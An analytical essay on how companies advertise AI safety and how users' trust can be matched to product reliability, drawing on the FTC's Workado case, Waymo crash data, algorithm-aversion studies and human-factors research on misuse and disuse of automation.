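# Marketing AI safety and earning calibrated trust

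## Trust, reliability and what counts as an AI safety product

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) advertise its safety as well as its abilities. They publish accuracy figures, name protective features and point to their safety records so that people will trust a product enough to buy and depend on it. Workado, an Arizona company, claimed that its "AI Content Detector" could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or a machine had written a text. According to *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the underlying model's developers had achieved no more than 74.5% accuracy on a mix of human and machine writing from outside academia.

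A figure like Workado's is a safety claim, meaning a statement to buyers, users or the public that a product is safe, accurate or protected. Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. In its final order against Workado, the FTC forbade the company to advertise how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim.

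Research on how such claims affect people's trust predates AI chatbots. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces it back to the 1980s, when studies found that people followed the advice of early computer decision aids even when it was plainly wrong. Too little trust also did harm, and contributed to a train accident in Baltimore. The review found no agreed definition of "appropriate trust", and the meanings of related terms vary between papers, so the terms need to be defined first.

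### Trust, reliance and reliability

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a product when they would lose something if it failed. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, give the field's most common wording, a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions under uncertainty. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that trust requires the user to run some risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. They judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for interpretable language processing, demand enough effort and put enough at stake to involve trust. A survey of customers who have tried a product only on toy questions may also fail to measure trust.

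Reliance is what a person does with a product's output, such as acting on it without checking. It usually follows trust, but a nurse whose hospital insists on a triage tool will rely on it whether or not she trusts it. Trust and reliance diverged in a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe. Information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See (2004) point out in *Trust in Automation* that reliance also comes in degrees. Researchers often blur these distinctions when they measure trust and reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026) note in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that studies have used how often a user follows the AI's predictions as a sign of both, so a reported rise in "trust" may be a change in behaviour with some other cause.

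Reliability is how often a product does what people rely on it to do, under the conditions in which they use it. The conditions matter most. Workado's 98.3% figure came from a real test on academic text, but the company promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose. Jacovi and Miller describe trusting a system as believing that it will keep a particular contract, spoken or unspoken, in a particular context. A model may be fit for one contract and useless for another, so a claim that it is reliable has to specify the task.

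Overtrust is trust above what the product's reliability supports, undertrust is trust below it, and calibrated trust is trust whose level matches the product's reliability for the task at hand. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, write this as a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

Here H is an estimate of the user's trust and M an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If Δ is above a chosen threshold, the user overtrusts; if it is below minus that threshold, the user undertrusts; anything in between counts as calibrated. Higher stakes call for a smaller threshold. Someone who believed Workado's figure and pasted in blog posts would have had a gap of about 0.24. The weak point of the formula is M. When Ding and colleagues built the formula into a chatbot and ran fifteen sessions, they found the same problem as with the text detector, because their own estimate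 of M started from a general benchmark and not from evidence about the task.

Overtrust and undertrust both hurt people. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* illustrates overtrust with the case of a Florida pastor who alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that he stayed home on ChatGPT's advice until he needed intensive care for a pulmonary embolism. Undertrust often sets in after a system makes an error, and it is harder to see because the harm lies in going without help that would have been good.

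### Calibrated by luck

Trust is warranted when the product's reliability causes it, so the trust would fall if the reliability fell. Some writers, including Benk and Sokol, use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably, but it is better to distinguish them when judging advertisements.

Jacovi and Miller imagine a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. Firms with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so this user's trust may well be close to the right level. But the interface doesn't make the model accurate, so the trust is unwarranted, and if it is calibrated, that is luck. Suppose the user believes the product is 95% reliable, and it is. Jacovi and Miller acknowledge that nobody suffers while the product stays good. But if an update lowers its reliability to 80% and leaves the interface unchanged, the user will still believe it is 95%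 reliable, with nothing to correct the error. Trust can also respond to reliability and still be too high, as when a user follows a product's test results closely but always overestimates its reliability by ten points.

They also propose a test in which researchers measure how much people trust the model, change its real trustworthiness by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with a perfect oracle, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how far the trust was warranted. The same reasoning can apply to an advertisement. If a firm would have printed the same words whatever its tests had found, the trust those words produce is unwarranted, even when the words happen to be true.

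Buyers seldom see how a model reaches its answers, so their trust has to rest mostly on its record. Jacovi and Miller call this extrinsic trust and describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if the model is good and the test cases resemble the cases the user will bring. The evidence can come from an expert's opinion, results in actual use, or a test set. Actual use supplies the most realistic cases, but the tester has little control over which ones appear. A test set can probe one property in depth, such as equal performance across races, but may bear little resemblance to real use. Sellers usually advertise a percentage without saying what kind of evidence it came from or how closely the test cases resemble the buyer's.

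### Two kinds of safety product

Some companies sell AI systems built solely to protect people, such as weapons scanners at school entrances, driver-assistance systems that brake for pedestrians, and detectors that flag machine-written essays. Others sell a general AI product with added protective features, such as content filters, parental controls, or monitoring that alerts someone when a conversation turns dangerous. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. Its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), described "stronger built-in safety protections", including notifications to parents "in limited high-risk situations". Both count as safety products here, though the companies selling them ask for trust in different ways.

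A school buying a weapon scanner needs it to do one task reliably, and can ask how many knives it misses and how many lunchboxes it flags by mistake. A parent deciding whether to let a teenager use a chatbot has a less precise judgment to make. The teenager wants it for homework or company, and the parent may agree because of its protective features. Trust in one feature then becomes reliance on the whole product, including the parts that feature doesn't cover. The contract also doesn't define "limited high-risk situations," so the parent has to guess which situations those are.

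Protective features can also fail unnoticed. Testers for Common Sense Media, a US group that promotes sensible use of digital media, talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that none of these accounts triggered a parental alert. OpenAI responded that most of this testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News's *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Either way, a parent could not have told from the lack of alerts whether their child was in trouble.

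Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of other available evidence. An example is a parent who notices skipped meals but sets the worry aside because no alert has come.

### When it pays to stop checking

Nobody can check everything, and people buy many AI products precisely so as to check less. There is a simple rule for when to skip the check: the error rate times the loss per error must be below the cost of a check. With reliability r, loss per error L and cost of a check c, and on the assumption that a check catches every error, skipping pays when

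(1 − r) × L < c, which is the same as r > 1 − c/L.

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to read invoices. A wrong payment costs her $1,000 and checking an invoice costs $5 of her time, so skipping the check saves money only if the system is more than 99.5% reliable. The seller tells her that it is 99.9% reliable, so she expects to lose only $1 per invoice by not checking, and she stops. If the true figure is 98%, her expected loss is $20 per invoice. Over a thousand invoices, she can expect to lose $15,000 more than if she had kept checking, because the seller overstated the system's reliability by 1.9 percentage points.

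The opposite mistake, undertrust, costs less in this example. If the system is 99.9% reliable and she believes it is 98% reliable, she keeps paying $5 to avoid an expected loss of $1, wasting $4 an invoice. A user who checks because of undertrust can never waste more than the price of the check, while overtrust can waste close to the full $1,000. This comparison holds only if undertrust leads to checking. Someone who refuses to use the product loses all its benefits, which may be worth far more than $5.

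The size of the bookkeeper's error about a system's reliability matters less than whether it changes her decision to check the work. If she believes a 98% reliable system is 90% reliable, she loses nothing, because she would check in either case. She also loses nothing if she believes a 99.6% reliable system is 99.9% reliable, because she would skip the check in either case. She loses money only when her belief and the true reliability fall on opposite sides of 99.5%. A calibration score that counts every gap alike doesn't distinguish these errors from the harmless ones.

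Real checks miss some errors. If her check caught only half of them, it would be worth half as much, and skipping it would make sense at 99% accuracy or above. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A text detector that misses a machine-written essay may do a teacher little harm, while one that flags an honest student can lead, as the FTC notes, to a false accusation of cheating. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so the teacher can't use it to decide whether to check. When the detector flags an honest student, the teacher has to do the checking but the student bears most of the loss if nobody does, so the teacher has less reason to check.

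The rule also needs a task with a right answer. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits only what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which the possible states and outcomes are well defined. They describe a hiker in fog who consults an AI tool at a fork in the trail. The tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is right about the distance. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees to shelter under when a storm comes, slips and suffers a head injury. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but the decision still went badly because other things mattered too. A parent who wonders whether a chatbot is good for a lonely child faces a problem more like the hiker's than the bookkeeper's. This limits where the arithmetic applies, but Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and many safety claims, such as the number of weapons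 found or texts correctly sorted, are about problems of that kind.

The bookkeeper knows how much work a check takes and can estimate what a wrong payment would cost, but she mostly has to take the reliability figure from the seller. The seller usually has a commercial target, a number it tries to raise, such as sign-ups, retention, satisfaction or a trust score. Claiming 99.9% reliability will generally raise that number more than claiming 98%. This raises the question of whether advertising safety rewards firms for gaining more trust than their products' reliability justifies.

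There are three main positions on what firms should do about public trust in AI. The first is that they should advertise safety to raise trust, because people who avoid a good product lose its benefits and a firm that can sell safety has a reason to build it. The second is that firms should aim for trust that matches a product's reliability, which would sometimes require them to lower their own customers' trust. The third is that firms should not market a safety claim until someone independent of the seller has tested it.

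## The case for raising trust by advertising safety

Supporters of advertising safety argue that if a machine is safer than what people use now, everyone who avoids it runs a needless risk, and the company that built it should tell them so. Waymo, a robotaxi company, makes this case on a public page of crash statistics. It says it shares the data voluntarily because the trust and safety of the communities it serves are "paramount". In an earlier update, Waymo cited medical professionals who call this kind of record "a public health breakthrough".

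Some public officials agree. The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) represents US states' highway safety offices. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes many deaths. Adkins wants people to judge the cars on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video", according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

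### The cost of avoiding a better machine

Adkins's complaint has some support from psychology. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants on when people reject an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast the class percentile of real business students. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's next ten forecasts or their own, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

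Choosing the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for choosing their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The same happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, although their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's mistakes consistently lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger mistakes usually had little effect on their confidence in that person.

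The participants in these studies turned against the model after they got accurate information about its errors. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that before seeing any results, participants either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. The studies therefore don't show that the public distrusts machines in general, though people often cite them as proof of this.

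Their own experiments found a preference for algorithms among people who had seen no errors. In one, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

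weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then moved to 152 would score 9/20, or 0.45. That was the average for people who thought the advice came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. Similar gaps appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. When 119 researchers who study judgment tried to predict the attraction result, on average they wrongly expected people to favour the human advice.

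Even with this preference, people relied on the algorithm too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates. People would have been most accurate if they had replaced their own guesses with the advice, but on average they moved only 34% of the way towards it. Seventy US national security professionals discounted all advice so heavily that, when it came from an algorithm, they forecast less accurately than lay people who received the same advice. These results are better evidence of undertrust than opinion polls, because the researchers knew how much weight the advice deserved.

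Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied widely with context and often resulted from how researchers had designed their studies. According to MIT Sloan, another analysis, of more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task needs no personal tailoring. This suggests that advertising might help by making a product seem more capable, but it can do that whether or not the product is any good.

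### Robotaxis and public trust

Robotaxis are a real case in which undertrust could lead to avoidable deaths. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published an independent comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same four cities had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

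Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more driving. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That is about three crashes, compared with 58 predicted by the human benchmark, so a few more could change the exact percentage, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison between human and driverless crash data exists, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

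Based on the IIHS figures, Waymo has about 2.8 fewer reportable crashes per million miles than human drivers. If distrust kept Waymo from replacing ten million miles of human driving a year, there would be about 28 more reportable crashes a year. This assumes that the robotaxi would replace a car on similar streets, since replacing a train trip would avoid no crashes.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS result "a key milestone for earning public trust", but surveys show most people are still wary. Kelley Blue Book reported that in a 2025 survey of 888 US adults by AAA, the American motoring club, only 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year earlier but below the 15% of 2022. In the same survey, 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*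 (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell over those six years, when Waymo was building up much of its record.

Survey results from 2026 were little better. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reported that although Waymo has driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, only 5% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless vehicles. Americans may be warming to the technology, as Broderick (2026) reported in October in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*.

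None of these figures shows that people trust robotaxis too little. The pollsters asked about comfort, willingness to ride and trust in general, and a person can feel uncomfortable in a vehicle while knowing that it is safe. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found something similar. Most Londoners felt uncomfortable, but they tended to believe that driverless cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. To find out whether people trust robotaxis too little, a pollster would have to ask how many crashes they expect per million miles from a Waymo car and from a human driver, then compare their answers with the respective rates of 1.28 and 4.06.

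Many of the questions also concern self-driving cars in general, while the good record is Waymo's. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate how often their cars crash. Being wary of the whole category may be a sensible response to that missing data. A campaign to raise trust in automated driving in general could also do harm. IIHS warns that many drivers already trust partial automation too much. These systems are sold in ordinary cars and require a human to stay alert at all times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers' preferences were shifting toward this kind of system. A general message that automation is safe would therefore reach many people who should be watching the road more closely.

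### Paying for safety work

Advertising might also make products safer. Safety teams and testing cost money, and a firm can earn it back only if customers notice the result. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that customers currently do not notice, so firms cannot charge more for this work. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, so investors who would reward safety may be unable to recognise it.

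Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hopes for what it calls a "race to the top", in which a firm that competes on safety pushes its rivals to become safer too. Advertising matters here because safety work puts no pressure on rivals if customers never hear about it.

But a firm can also advertise safety work that it has not done. Suppose a firm gains V when buyers believe its safety claim, and the work that would make the claim true costs C. A firm that does the work and advertises it earns V − C. A firm that only advertises earns V unless someone exposes it, which happens with probability q and costs it V plus a penalty P. On average it earns V − q(V + P). Doing the work pays better only when

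C < q(V + P).

If the safety work costs $10 million, being believed is worth $40 million and the penalty for exposure is $10 million, the chance of exposure must be above 20% for honesty to be more profitable. At a 5% chance, a firm that only pretends to do the work comes out $7.5 million ahead. Even if better advertising doubled the value of being believed to $80 million, the pretender would still be $5.5 million ahead, because it would benefit from the increase too. Advertising makes safety work profitable only where buyers, or someone they listen to, can often tell a true claim from a false one. Where they can't, buyers discount every claim alike, in what economists call a "market for lemons".

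Honest firms are also at a disadvantage because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, a company that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, who can use them against it. A rival that says little avoids this risk. The researchers therefore recommend independent certification and expect little from voluntary disclosure.

Robotaxis offer a small practical test of the race to the top. On Waymo's page, David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, praises the company for publishing its crashes and mileage and hopes that others will "follow suit". In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo was still the only company that volunteered its driverless mileage. Waymo's publicity may well have paid for some of its safety work, but it has not led rivals to be as open, and without their mileage nobody can tell whether it has made their cars safer.

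### Whether adoption waits for trust

The remaining argument is a commercial one, that people will not use AI they do not trust. Governments that want their economies to benefit from AI make it too. Its supporters can point to large surveys. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and global figures in which fewer than half of respondents said they trusted AI systems at all.

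Pew asked about the conduct of companies, and a person who thinks a company is reckless can still find its translation tool accurate. The public's lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the answer, because 55% of the AI experts Pew surveyed gave the same one. Advertising that explained the products better would have told those experts little new.

Many people also evidently rely on AI products they have doubts about. Zehnle and colleagues note that billions of consumers use AI every day through tools like ChatGPT, even though earlier research often found consumers resistant to it. Trust may matter more for robotaxis, where a failure could injure the passenger, but low ridership is weak evidence of that. In a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that about one in fourteen had ridden in a self-driving vehicle. The services run in only some cities,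 so most of the other respondents may never have had the chance to ride in one.

People may also come to trust the technology after they use it. Matthew Conde of AAA Idaho expects that some fears "may quickly subside" once people have experience of it. He may be right, but rides teach people very little about crash rates. On the IIHS figures, a passenger who travels 1,000 miles by Waymo has about a 0.13% chance of being in a reportable crash, compared with about 0.41% if the cars were only as safe as human drivers. At either rate, almost every passenger would arrive safely and feel reassured, so passengers can't learn the difference from their own rides. Someone has to collect the records and tell the public about them, which gives a company with a strong record a good reason to advertise it.

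### When advertising safety is justified

A company is right to raise trust by advertising when its product is more reliable than people believe and its claims would change if that reliability changed. Workado's 98.3% accuracy claim for its text detector meets neither condition.

Waymo comes much closer. Independent researchers have confirmed that its cars crash less often, and it links its statistics to federal crash reports so that others can check them. People probably underestimate its safety, but this is unproven because no survey has asked the right question. Waymo's claims could also stop matching its record. The law requires it to report crashes but not miles driven, so if its crash rate rose, it could stop publishing the mileage that would reveal the rise. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the present data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a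 large-scale expansion".

Even a company with an excellent product has a reason to hide its product's mistakes. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants made worse choices after seeing the better forecaster's mistakes, so hiding those mistakes would have earned participants more money. But people who never see a product's mistakes can't notice when it starts making more.

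## The case for matching trust to reliability

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long treated both too much trust and too little as hazards. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

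### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley set out the field's usual names for these failures. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little. Both words describe behaviour, whereas overtrust and undertrust describe attitudes that often lead to it. A third term, abuse, covers designers who automate a job, or managers who introduce the automation, without enough thought for how people will perform alongside it. A hospital would be abusing automation if it bought a triage tool and then dismissed the nurses who could have checked it. The remaining staff would probably misuse the tool, because they would have no time to check it themselves.

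Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a school's scanner catches 95% of weapons and wrongly flags only 2% of harmless bags. If 1,000 students come in each day and one bag in 10,000 holds a weapon, the guards will face about 200 false alarms for every weapon that arrives, so any single alarm has less than a 0.5% chance of being real. After a few weeks, many guards would start letting students through despite the alarm.

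The guards are right that almost every alarm is false. The seller might conclude that they trust the scanner too little and send them a video about its accuracy, but the video wouldn't reduce the false alarms. Low use of a safety product is therefore weak evidence that its users need more persuasion.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways in which trust can fail to match what a machine can do. One is poor calibration, where the overall level of trust is wrong. Office workers who use chatbots may well trust them too much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. These figures suggest overtrust but don't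 prove it, because it can be reasonable to skip checks that take more effort than they save, even if some mistakes get through.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large change in the machine produces only a small change in trust. Suppose a programmer uses an AI coding assistant whose code works the first time in 50% of cases, and she believes the figure is 70%. A new version raises the true figure to 95%, but her estimate rises only to 75%. Her trust rose five points while the assistant improved by 45, so she went from overtrusting it to undertrusting it. If the new version had reached only 72.5% and her trust had risen at the same rate, her estimate would also have been 72.5%. She would have looked perfectly calibrated, so a survey that measures trust only once can easily miss poor resolution.

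Specificity is whether trust matches the reliability of a particular part of a system at a particular time. Imagine a chatbot that is right about 98% of everyday facts but only 58% of the academic references it supplies. If four-fifths of a student's questions are about everyday facts, its overall reliability is 90%. A student who trusts every answer at 90% is calibrated to the chatbot as a whole, but she trusts its facts too little and its references too much. She will check facts that hardly need it and may hand in references that do not exist.

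People can lose trust in one part of a system without losing trust in the rest. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. This is harder with chatbots because they present facts and references in the same window and the same fluent prose. After seeing a single example of a hallucination (a plausible but false answer), one participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said that now "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

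Trust also has to keep up with changing conditions. A lane-keeping system may work well on a dry afternoon and lose the road markings in heavy rain, so a driver who relaxes equally in both has low temporal specificity. Lee and See describe evidence that trust adjusts gradually, with the largest change straight after a fault and smaller ones later. In its simplest form, the pattern is

T(t) = T₁ + (T₀ − T₁)e^(−t/τ).

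Here T₀ is the old level of trust, T₁ the level that fits the machine's new reliability, t the time since the change, and τ a constant that measures how slowly the person adjusts. Suppose an update cuts a product's reliability from 95% to 80%, and τ is 20 uses. After 20 uses, trust will still be about 85.5%. In one set of experiments, an equation of this type accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. The equation assumes that people can see the faults, which users of AI products often can't.

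### Trust that reliability causes

Trust can pass all these tests at a given moment and still have the wrong cause. Jacovi and Miller therefore ask for warranted trust, which would fall if the product got worse. They cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly improving their accuracy. In another, even data scientists who understood some of the mathematics came to trust models without good reason. Lee and See describe a survey of over 1,400 people in which a website's credibility depended heavily on details such as fast responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation, all of which a firm can buy without improving its product.

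Jacovi and Miller also defend distrust when a product's real weaknesses cause it. Few products will be reliable at everything, and people can still use a flawed one if they know where it fails. Their example is a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time but makes its errors in a pattern. Suppose a credit model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and a bank sees equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows this can accept the model's answer for salaried applicants, reverse it for self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time. An officer who knew only its overall accuracy of 50% would discard the model. A seller who discloses where a product fails can therefore make it more useful, even though doing so lowers some customers' trust.

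### What follows for advertising

A message that raises trust without changing reliability can help only people who trusted the product too little. For everyone else it makes no difference or does harm. Haritz and colleagues similarly warn that communication about an unsafe or poorly understood system produces "unjustified confidence".

Most advertisements reach both groups. The bookkeeper with the 98% reliable invoice reader loses an average of $15 per invoice if she stops checking. A small shop that uses the same reader, but would lose only $100 from a wrong payment, gains an average of $3 per invoice by stopping, because it saves the $5 check and loses an average of $2 to wrong payments. If both now check every invoice and a campaign about "invoices you can trust" persuades them to stop, the campaign does more harm than good if more than a sixth of the affected invoices come from businesses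 like the bookkeeper's. An advertisement that gave the true figure of 98% would lead the shop to stop checking and the bookkeeper to keep checking.

Lee and See describe a trap in which people don't use a machine because they distrust it, and so never learn what it can do. With some kinds of automation, such as a pump controller, operators can't watch it work unless they rely on it. Raising trust at the start could get people out of this trap, which gives some support to the case for advertising.

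It matters how high marketing raises users' expectations. In one study, operators read a description of the automation's purpose and had a great deal of faith in it before they saw how it performed. Other research found that people who expect automation to be perfect may abandon it when they discover that it isn't. Overselling can therefore cause disuse as well as misuse, and telling new users the true error rate gives them less reason to feel let down.

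### Aiming for trustworthiness instead

In *A Point of View*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill asks whether the familiar question "How can we restore trust?" misses the point. She argues that institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give people evidence of it, then leave people to decide whether to trust them.

This is a fair criticism of any firm that makes calibration its only goal, because the firm can reach that goal without improving its product. If teachers think a text detector is right 90% of the time but it is right only 60%, the firm can improve the detector or persuade the teachers to expect 60%. Both close the gap, but the second leaves teachers with a detector that is hardly worth using. O'Neill's aim would require the firm to improve the detector.

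Human-factors researchers can reply that people need more than trustworthiness to know when to depend on a product. Haritz and colleagues argue that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system that nobody understands. Evidence of safety also fails if buyers never see it or misread it, and a firm can find this out only by comparing what people believe about the product with what it does. O'Neill is right that trustworthiness should come first. Measuring trust is still useful for checking whether buyers saw and understood the evidence, but a firm that treats a higher trust score as success is again pursuing the goal she criticises.

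### Whether people can trust software at all

Some philosophers say that people rely on software rather than trust it, because trust requires a being with motives or commitments. A person who relies on a stool to hold their weight has no reason to feel betrayed if it breaks. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who would not "in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one designed to serve his interests, though he might rely on it heavily. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes another distinction, in which relying on someone means predicting what they will do and trusting them means judging what they ought to do.

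Several critics connect this objection to marketing. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense that serves "ethics washing", a show of ethics. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports a similar charge that industry and politicians use the phrase to win as many customers as possible, and adds that the phrase encourages people to think of AI as human.

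*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defends a broader use of "trust", partly because people ordinarily use the word to mean relying on a system to do what they expect. Jacovi and Miller keep the word because people attribute intentions to AI models and can feel betrayed by them, whereas nobody feels betrayed by a stool.

The case for calibration holds even if people can only rely on software, not trust it, because they should still rely on it no more than its reliability supports. The objection is a bigger problem for advertisements that describe how much a company cares. When Waymo calls the trust and safety of communities "paramount", it describes its own motives, not how often its cars crash. Jacovi and Miller class trust in a developer as trust between people, which their test for warranted trust does not cover. A customer may have good reasons to think well of a company without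 knowing how reliable its product is.

### Decisions without a right answer

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol object to researchers who use calibration as a general measure of whether people decide well with AI's help. Despite the title, they do not argue that trust is irrelevant.

They argue that calibration assumes someone can say which answers are correct, the standard for judging them stays the same, and the goals and options are known in advance. The first and third assumptions fail in their example of a hiker in the fog. Nobody could have told the hiker which path would avoid an injury, and the choice between left and right omitted waiting for the fog to clear or turning back. The second can fail because AI may change what its users want, and so how they judge it.

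Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision. A person can choose between options, choose a way of deciding (such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating), or work out which goals and options matter. The question of whether to trust an AI system concerns only delegation, one strategy on the second level. Benk and Sokol want AI tools that help with all three levels, and say that studies often narrow open-ended problems until calibration can be applied to them.

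Matching trust to reliability is a serious problem for companies that sell chatbots as companions. A lonely teenager who has come to prefer a chatbot's company will judge it partly by preferences the chatbot helped form, and no reliability figure can settle whether the chatbot was good for the teenager. But a firm can measure well-defined parts of the product, such as how often a parent receives an alert after a tester mentions suicide. Where it can't measure, it has less basis for a safety claim, and the difficulty of measuring doesn't justify a vaguer one.

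### Products with no single reliability figure

A general chatbot answers questions about tax, poetry and chest pain, so a user's trust has to match many reliability figures rather than one. Robert Hoffman raised a similar problem about his word processor, which Jacovi and Miller discuss. He was sure that it would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones, and he concluded that trust "is not a single state". They reply that trust in a product to do a particular task has a correct level, though trust in the product as a whole may not.

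Some users already make such distinctions. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025, and asked those who used chatbots how hallucinations had affected their trust. About half reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. The survey did not measure how reliable the chatbot was for each person's tasks, so it can't show who reacted correctly.

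About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One user trusted ChatGPT fully "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. It makes sense to depend on a product less when more is at stake, but the chatbot is no more accurate when the stakes are low, and this user would still need to know which tasks it does well.

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recommend "hopeful skepticism" towards generative AI instead of trust. They complain that companies market it as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures. Scepticism would protect people from the worst overtrust, but anyone who applied it evenly would check a chatbot's everyday facts as carefully as its references, and would waste more time as the models improved. Part of their evidence is a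 set of 2023 accuracy figures for models that OpenAI has since replaced.

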